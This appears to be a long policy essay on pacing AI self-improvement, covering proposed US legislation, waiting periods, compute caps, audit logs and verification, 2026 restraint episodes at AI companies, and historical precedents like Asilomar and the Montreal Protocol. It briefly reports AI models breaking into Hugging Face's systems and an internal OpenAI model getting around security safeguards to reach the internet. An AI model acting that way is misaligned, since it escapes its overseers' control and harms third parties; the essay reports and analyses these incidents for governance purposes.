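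Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft about state laws. Amodei's November principles are also closer to the FRONTIER Act than the draft was. They call for testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license, and for the government to be able to block both releases and internal use through a "well-defined administrative process". Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated research.

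Neither bill would do much to slow self-improvement, because research could speed up steadily for a year without any single model posing an imminent catastrophe. A government could still stop the most dangerous model it knew about, but it would need an agency that understands frontier models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the act does little to establish one. The office would have to license evaluators, define what counts as a substantial change to a model, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders.

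### Preparing first or limiting now

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would start by building this kind of expertise. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations that they think would be worth following even if automated research turned out to be fairly safe. They recommend giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, at least $84 million a year, which is about what Anthropic earned every eleven hours in the third quarter. They also recommend a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, and a demonstration data centre where outsiders could verify everything the chips do.

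Fist and colleagues propose defining in advance what a slowdown would involve and deciding later whether to carry it out. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the abilities that AI already has. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. Fist and colleagues worry that an unprepared government would panic and do something worse, such as banning new data centres.

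The risk is that the government sets its thresholds after companies have passed them. When Fist and colleagues published in August, Epoch AI's data showed no recent speedup, but METR found one at Anthropic two months later. Preparation also doesn't restrain anybody in the meantime. But a limit that nobody can check mostly restrains the companies that would have been careful anyway, and verification technology takes time to build. There is therefore a strong case for starting the preparation now, but a weaker one for delaying all limits until it is finished.

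Their plan also includes extending the American lead in AI. Fist and Khan explain in a shorter version on the blog Noahpinion that a lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks. A reader objected that staying ahead presumably means continuing the same research that pacing is meant to limit. This objection applies less to tighter chip controls and stronger protection against theft, which mainly slow rivals. It applies more to adding electricity and data centres, which also speeds up the leader unless a rule limits what the extra chips can do.

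The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, wants restrictions to start before any threshold is reached. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) calls on countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe, a demand he takes from Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. He also wants countries to invest now in hardware verification for a later deal that includes China and the United States.

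Brakel's short statement doesn't define the limit or explain who would decide that the research had succeeded. A company could agree to the limit but interpret it as covering only full RSI, which it doesn't practise anyway. He could reply that pressure doesn't have to be as precise as a statute, and that countries without a frontier developer can apply it today. These countries have some leverage because they can restrict sales in their markets, but a company that expects to gain a decisive lead might accept losing some of those sales for a while.

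### A pause and a deal with China

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be built safely.

Lifland mostly disagrees with the third reason. He doesn't expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, so he thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. The American lead over China is far shorter, so the United States can't slow down alone for long enough. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race,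 he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, and also try to slow China down.

The first reason is a better objection to a long pause than to this plan. If China kept working during a three-month pause, the United States would lose at most about three months of its lead. That could be most of the lead, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind. Whether the pause is worth that loss depends on the chance that it leads to a deal, and nobody has good evidence about this. Chinese officials might see an American pause as a sign of seriousness or as a chance to catch up, or they might suspect that the research had continued in secret. A pause they could verify would be much more convincing.

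Lifland points to two possible deals, Plan A and Plan S. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, companies would publish their algorithmic advances, and governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Plan S is a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence from being built until it is safe. The treaty would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, monitor smaller ones and track AI chips.

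The cap in Plan S is a hundredth of the $10^{26}$ operations at which California's law starts to apply. But if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given ability threefold each year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would fit under the cap in a little over four years. To prevent this, the treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, but a few people working on a better algorithm are much harder to find than a building full of chips.

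The AI Futures Project also suggests slowing research without stopping it by capping the share of computing power that goes to improving AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustration in which the cap cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, with 51% going to serving customers. This research would then have about 30% of its previous computing power. If staff and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumed, and only the experiments shrank, progress in algorithms would fall to about 55% of its old pace. If AI did most of the research, the cap would also shrink the supply of AI labour, and progress could fall to nearer 30%.

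Lifland prefers such caps to another of Amodei's proposals, blocking models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities. Judging safeguards takes expertise that regulators mostly lack, and companies would dispute every decision. Companies could also dispute which research counts towards a cap, but an auditor could at least start from a number of chip-hours. A cap also leaves a company more computing power to sell to customers, which offsets some of what it loses by slowing down.

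### What counts as using a model for research

It is less clear what Amodei's waiting period would forbid. An engineer who asks the new model to write training code is plainly using it for research. Other uses are harder to classify, such as grading another model's answers, producing training data for that model, or repairing a program that both the research and billing departments use. A safety team could use the new model to build a monitoring tool that later helps researchers work faster. If the company sells the new model during the waiting period, some customers may be rival developers, and the company would have to find out how they were using it.

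A rule that depends on purpose is hard to enforce, because the same request can serve several purposes. annawang suggests a broader ban, under which a company could use a new model internally only for safety testing until the period ends. An auditor would then only have to show that the company had used the model for something else. The ban would also prevent harmless uses, such as help with the company's accounts.

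Under annawang's proposal, a company sends the auditor a "hash", a short code computed from the model's exact parameters, and the waiting period starts when the auditor receives it. If the company changes even one parameter, the hash no longer matches, so the company can't register an early version and then use a later, better one when the wait ends. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90, because some problems only appear in long tasks or in large groups of agents.

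The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered forbidding this too, but thought companies would then submit fewer versions for testing and keep collecting better algorithms they couldn't yet use, so the next model might improve suddenly by a large amount. In an emergency, the auditor could allow one named version to be used early, for instance to defend against a model that was already causing damage.

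The remaining difficulty is that a realistic safety test of a model's research ability involves asking it to do research, and staff who read the results could learn something useful. A company could also run far more of these tests than safety requires. An auditor might limit the number of tests or keep the results from the research teams, but would then have to understand what good testing involves.

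### What evaluators, logs and chips can reveal

Embedded evaluators could judge such cases better than a regulator who sees only reports. With access like an employee's, they could read internal messages, ask why a job was running, and notice when a "test" had produced code for the next model. Anthropic says its evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents, and track measures such as how much of the research AI does, how agents are overseen, and how computing power is used.

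Outside evaluators can't watch tens of thousands of agents, so they will depend on the company's records. If the company can redact their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's, they may also be unable to publish a breach they find. A law could fix this by requiring them to report breaches confidentially to a regulator. But evaluators can check only companies that give them access, and those in San Francisco can't determine whether a developer in China is keeping a similar promise.

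Usage logs cover much more activity. Dean and Larsen propose that a company record every job that runs on its chips, including the user, the model, the data and the chip-hours. The company would adjust for the different speeds of its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. The same records could help verify a waiting period. If each entry identified the model by its hash, an auditor could search for jobs that used the new model before the period ended.

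A company that wanted to cheat could label research as customer service, run it through a customer's account, or leave it out of the log. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand this kind of cheating, but they think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

Even a 6% error would let a large developer hide a lot of research. If a company has 500,000 chips and the error is a share of its total computing power, it could hide the work of 30,000 chips. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, manages roughly $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, about 29,000 chips could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days. A 6% error is therefore small enough for enforcing a cap on the overall pace of research, but a developer could hide an entire frontier training run within it. Embedded evaluators would have a better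 chance of noticing such a run, because many employees would have to know about it.

Monitoring the chips from outside requires less trust in the company. An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre contains can calculate the most computing it could have done and compare this with the logs. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing power without the other country's help. Such monitoring might reveal a large data centre, but it would probably reveal little about whether the chips inside were serving customers or training a new model. Hardware that recorded the type of work could help, which is one reason Fist and colleagues want testbeds and prizes for verification technology.

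Smaller runs are harder to find. At the same speed, a training run of $10^{24}$ operations, the cap in Plan S, needs only about 290 chips for 100 days. A treaty with that cap would have to account for small groups of chips all over the world.

### Why training compute is a poor measure of capability

Limits on training compute would be easier to enforce than most alternatives if compute were a good measure of what a model can do. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than $10^{26}$ operations, and many with considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another Anthropic co-founder later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

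Someone replying to backslashN's post points out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, may well have used more compute. So although the disclosure means that a model below the threshold can be at the frontier, it doesn't mean that compute is irrelevant.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the same threshold for a frontier model as California's law. Most of this year's Claude models would fall below it, so the commerce secretary couldn't use an emergency order to stop them. The bill requires the responsible official to consider advances in algorithms when reviewing the threshold. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the official can only raise it.

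The bill's financial thresholds are harder to evade than its compute threshold. A company needs an independent evaluator if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, and has also trained at least one model above the compute threshold. A frontier developer can hardly avoid meeting the financial conditions, but it would be exempt if all its models stayed below the compute threshold. Congress could fix much of this problem by covering every capable model from a company that meets the spending threshold.

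backslashN worries that the disclosure is also bad news for treaties, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to train dangerous models. That is a fair criticism of any plan that publishes better algorithms and relies on monitoring only the biggest clusters. Plan S is less exposed because its cap is so much lower, though it depends on finding small clusters.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* had already identified a related problem with adding up all the operations in training. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, improved greatly through reinforcement learning that probably took less than 10% as much computing as pretraining GPT-4o, so the total counted toward a threshold would have risen by less than a tenth.

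Limits based on pretraining loss, which Pachocki proposed, avoid part of the problem. Loss measures the result of training, so a company can't get under the limit by finding a more efficient algorithm. An evaluator could check the loss by running the model on text the company has never seen. Kaplan values loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit would also need tests of what the finished model can do.

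Computing power is still reasonable to monitor across a whole company. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer that finds a better algorithm can train a frontier model with fewer operations, but it still has to run the experiments that lead to the next improvement. A cap on all of its research computing would include those experiments, which a threshold for each training run leaves out.

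## What companies and governments did in 2026 when restraint was tried

No American law yet caps research computing or makes a company wait before it uses a new model for research. But companies and the US government held back frontier AI in other ways during 2026, and four episodes give the most direct evidence so far of how rivals behave when someone holds back. The sample is very small, all four episodes happened within about six months, and most of the public record comes from the companies and officials involved, who want to look responsible. The episodes are fairly good evidence of what companies will agree to, but they reveal little about the downsides of restraint, most of which have not had time to appear.

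| Episode | Who decided | What it limited | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, early summer | US government | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages |
| White House Accord, September 29 | Six companies and the president | Nothing directly, but it calls for controls and audits | All six signed together |
| Anthropic's threshold, November 10 | Anthropic | Nothing directly, but it calls for more monitoring and security | They have no common threshold |
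| Anthropic's voluntary steps, November 30 | Anthropic | Its next training run, new releases, and research with new models | OpenAI had already delayed some training in September |

### Export controls on Claude and GPT-5.6

The US government imposed the most drastic restraint of the year. Early in the summer, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had triggered these restrictions, so OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into tiers with restricted access.

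Anthropic has not said what the suspension cost. Its revenue in the second quarter averaged about $0.9 billion a week. If a fifth of that depended on the two models, and none of those customers switched to an older Claude model, a three-week suspension would have cost about half a billion dollars, or roughly 5% of the quarter's revenue. That is a large sum, but a company growing as fast as Anthropic can absorb it.

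OpenAI could not take full advantage of Anthropic's absence, because the government restricted OpenAI's model too. A company would want a rule that binds everyone to work this way. But the government restricted only models that had reached a certain level of ability, so a company slightly behind the leaders could keep selling. Customers could also still download Chinese open-weight models.

The episode shows that the US government can quickly take a frontier model off the market under existing law, and that companies will comply. It is much weaker evidence that the government could slow self-improvement. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology away from foreign buyers, and nothing in Nolan's account suggests that either company had to stop using its models for research. By early November, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. Nolan also writes that the administration acted with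 few rules and little transparency. Companies that can't predict which abilities will trigger a suspension have another reason to keep their best models private, where they can still speed up research.

### The White House Accord

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and this alarmed many people inside and outside the industry. Staff across the industry published their letter on pacing soon afterwards, and by September Amodei was calling for a slowdown. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

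1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

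The accord covers training as well as release, so it applies earlier than many current laws. But it doesn't limit the pace of research or what a company may use a model for. A company could automate all of its research and still comply, as long as its controls worked.

The accord also has no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

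All six companies could sign on the same day because companies of their size can easily afford audits and committees, and none of them had to give up a product or a training run. In the two-firm race game, a promise without a fine doesn't change either company's best choice. On the day of the signing, OpenAI unveiled a large set of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

The accord might still help indirectly. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and independent auditors could eventually give each company better information about whether its rivals keep their promises. But the best example of outside scrutiny so far, METR's assessment of Anthropic, did not result from the accord, since it began in August, about seven weeks before the signing.

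### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, also includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company would meet this threshold if it had a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it reached what the policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress", meaning that AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate.

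Anthropic judges this by comparing its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that only hired more people or bought more chips would not meet the threshold. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting such a doubling.

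Anthropic changed the policy's wording after readers noticed that the threshold in an earlier version could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The difference is large because overall progress rises much less than productivity does. Anthropic would have met the threshold months earlier on the productivity reading, based on the fourfold gain that staff reported in the spring. Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly affect the policy's substance.

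Anthropic's public position changed quickly as it prepared to sell shares. In its original prospectus of October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration of R&D by AI until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened to it once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for such an acceleration, though it had not found that any current model exceeded it. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company also said it had no plan to let Claude design and build frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, and that it was considering a policy change to preserve human control. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

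METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed this line by July 15, almost four months before the company said so. But Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not crossed it by then. Cotra concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

A company that waits for benchmark results will usually be late to learn that its progress has sped up. If its rate of progress jumped from 15 points a year to 29, the two slopes in METR's analysis, after a month it would be only a little over one point ahead of its old trend, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. After three months it would be 3.5 points ahead. Allowing Anthropic to act on its expectations is a sensible way to avoid this delay, but it makes the decision much harder for outsiders to check. METR could not publish Anthropic's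 forecasts for future models because the company redacted them.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. At that point, according to Zinner, the company aims to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. Another goal was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a version of this goal, for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, as completed on October 6, almost three months early.

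These precautions are useful, and they make sense for a company that warns investors it "may lose visibility" over parts of its own work. But a company can take all of them while its research keeps accelerating. The threshold therefore did more to inform the public than to restrain Anthropic, and even the public had to look for it. Zinner found the announcement in an amendment to the prospectus, but no separate one in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors may have gotten the news first because companies can be liable for misleading people who buy their shares. As of December 2, the July version of the policy was still in force, so Anthropic had not yet made the change it said it was considering.

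### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier, stricter *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. But if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

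Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accuses the company of abandoning its promises to pause unsafe development and of removing key tripwires for self-improvement. The institute is not a neutral source, since it campaigns against such research and published this the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. But the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does separate what Anthropic plans to do itself from stronger recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

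Other companies have similar exceptions. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, it may adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's framework from the same year, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

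No company seems to have formally used such an exception yet. The closest case is Anthropic's rewrite, which weakened the commitment instead of invoking the exception. This is a bad sign for voluntary promises, because a company can rewrite its policy without proving that a rival has behaved badly.

The reasoning behind these exceptions is also weaker than it looks. A company can fairly say that its safeguards matter less if an equally dangerous product is already on the market, but that doesn't mean it adds little risk by joining a race to build the next one. In the two-firm game, the second company to race adds slightly more risk than the first.

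OpenAI has also pledged that if it reaches "critical", the highest risk tier in its policy, it will pause development until it can build better controls. According to Nolan, Fortune reported in the summer that several outside safety experts thought OpenAI might have reached that tier, but the company had not confirmed this. As with Anthropic's threshold, the company itself decides whether it has been reached, but OpenAI has a much stronger reason to say it hasn't.

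### What Anthropic did on November 30

Twenty days after telling investors that it had met its threshold, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January and adopting its 14-day waiting period. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

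The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws it found in its own systems, and Reuters reports that it delayed the full internal use of one frontier model.

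Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. At METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent rate of progress, six weeks corresponds to a little over three points of capability. The actual loss should be smaller, because the researchers can keep improving their methods before the run starts and the chips can be used for other work. The January model may therefore be better than the November one would have been.

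Moving the staff may set Anthropic back more than the delay, which has an end date, because a senior researcher who works on security for a year is missing from capabilities research all that time. Some of the security work also helps Anthropic commercially, because it makes its models harder to steal and safer to sell. The steps are good evidence that a leading company will give up some speed without a law, but Anthropic chose how large they were, and it probably chose a slowdown it could tolerate.

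### Whether a small step is worth taking

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude would pass between the start of full self-improvement and the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would give humanity 84 more days. When he responded to Amodei's September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate, and that the driver should stop the car.

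His figure of 84 days is deliberately generous to Anthropic, because it assumes that nothing improves during the wait. If each new model triples the speed of research, six waits delay development by only 56 days. So he is right that 14 days isn't enough time to solve any hard problem in alignment. Amodei would probably agree, since he calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step".

They disagree much more about whether Anthropic should do more by itself. Häggström argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. He supports SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, have defended it.

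Amodei argues for staying in the race because Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

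Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this leads other companies to copy the race for capabilities as well as the safer practices. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's account a company in second place can still raise others' standards. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what matters in recruiting.

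The two-firm game helps separate these positions. If one company stops racing while its rival continues, the chance of disaster falls from 20% to 12%, but the company's own expected payoff falls from 40 to 8.8. Häggström cares about the chance of disaster, while a company that wants to survive cares about the payoff. But the game leaves out Amodei's main claim, that the winner's carefulness matters. If Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals, its withdrawal could make the outcome worse even if it slowed the race. If Anthropic is only slightly more careful, it probably does more harm by speeding up the race than good by setting an example. Anthropic's own statements can't settle how much more careful it is, but whether rivals copy its restraint is at least some evidence about its influence.

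### How rivals responded

OpenAI came closest to matching Anthropic. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). They proposed these measures for the industry, and Lotz reports no waiting period at OpenAI.

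But OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. This was more than two months before Anthropic announced its own delay, so OpenAI wasn't copying Anthropic. The September delay is better evidence that a company will hold back during a race when its own model alarms it. Basu reports that Altman also said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

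The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reports. This came too early to be a response to Anthropic, but it suggests that at least one major rival still saw automated research as an achievement to advertise. Meta and xAI had signed the White House Accord, and Meta's chief scientist had signed the staff letter. But news coverage in the first days after the announcement reported no matching delay or waiting period at either company, or at any Chinese developer. A few days is too short to conclude that nobody will follow, especially since a company could lengthen its tests without announcing it.

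No Chinese company signed the accord. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk, and in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each side could use it to warn the other about an accident, but it wouldn't slow research. Amodei isn't relying on Chinese developers to match Anthropic's six-week delay. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China, including tighter controls on chips, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. If every American developer copied the delay and Chinese developers did not, the United States would lose at most six weeks of that advantage. It could probably accept that loss once, but not with every generation of models unless the other measures slowed China by as much.

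## How restrictions on other technologies fared under competition

AI companies have tried restraint for only a few months. Scientists and governments have restricted some other technologies for decades, even though anyone who broke the rules could gain money, fame or military strength. Four restrictions have a long enough record to learn from: those on gene splicing, biological weapons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the editing of human embryos.

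### Gene splicing

In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join DNA from different sources and copy it inside bacteria. Some biologists worried that this "recombinant DNA" could give a common gut bacterium a cancer gene or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until a conference could assess the danger. These experiments either gave bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance or joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria.

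Many scientists protested the request to pause some recombinant DNA experiments, and nobody could enforce it, but all of them observed it for the seven months it lasted, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the rules in July 1976. Scientists doing the riskiest experiments had to work behind airlocks and shower before they left. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH money, which paid for most of this research. Congress passed no law, so the rules did not bind companies that used private money.

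Researchers lost little by waiting seven months when nobody had a product to sell. By 1977, teams at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Harvard were racing to copy the insulin gene, which could be worth a fortune. The historian Doogab Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) that a young UCSF researcher used a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues learned of the breach on February 4 but kept working with the copied genes before eventually destroying them. The group then published a version of the experiment that it said used a certified plasmid.

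The breach came out through rumours and a reporter's phone call. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly when a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar work. Nothing in Yi's account suggests that UCSF lost its funding. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

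Boyer found a legal way around the rules. He had co-founded Genentech in 1976 and didn't want to work in a maximum-security laboratory, so he hired chemists to build the insulin gene from scratch. The rules were meant for unknown fragments of natural DNA and did not cover a synthetic gene. Genentech and its partners produced insulin in bacteria in September 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with them. The restriction had pushed Genentech towards a safer method. A limit on one method of improving AI would also push companies towards other methods, which might not be safer.

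The NIH began to relax its strict rules on recombinant DNA research in late 1978, as evidence grew that the danger was small. Those rules therefore faced commercial competition for only about two years, and Yi finds little evidence that they effectively regulated the race for insulin. Berg doubts that his approach would work again, partly because newer disputes are often "beset with economic self-interest" (Berg 2004, *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*).

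### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had renounced its own germ weapons in 1969. It already had nuclear weapons, and germ weapons could have given poorer enemies a cheap alternative.

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, ratified it, and expanded its weapons programme anyway. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made drugs and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, says he can think of no better example of a government secretly doing something widely seen as unethical.

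The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The treaty's formal remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and never faced a formal penalty.

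Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991, more than sixteen years after the treaty took effect. Earlier inspections might have removed this suspicion as a reason for the programme, though Soviet leaders may have had others.

Biological weapons are an uncomfortable precedent for restricting AI because a plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons, just as a data centre that serves customers can also train a new model. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme also weakens the argument that a large secret project will leak because so many people know about it. An American company can't guard its secrets as closely as a police state can, but a government running its own AI project might be able to.

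### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production. They later agreed to end it, and a global ban on most production took effect in 2010.

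DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, supported the treaty. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that it did so largely out of self-interest. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for more than a decade, and profits were thin. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies could make them. But customers would not buy them while CFCs remained cheap, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. By its own account in *MIT Technology Review*, DuPont spent $500 million developing substitutes.

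Customers could accept the higher price of substitutes because CFCs made up a small part of a product's price. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or less than 4%, to the price of the refrigerator.

DuPont also wanted to be sure that its European rivals would not gain an advantage. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because the United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the 1970s while European governments did not.

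The Montreal Protocol reduced the benefits of staying outside it. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also restricted trade in products containing CFCs. A country that refused to join could keep making CFCs but lost most of its foreign customers.

Members faced milder penalties. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes a ten-member committee that could question countries, publicise their failures and recommend action. The committee helped make aid to poorer countries conditional on their reporting data. When Mauritania was threatened with losing this aid, it complied almost immediately.

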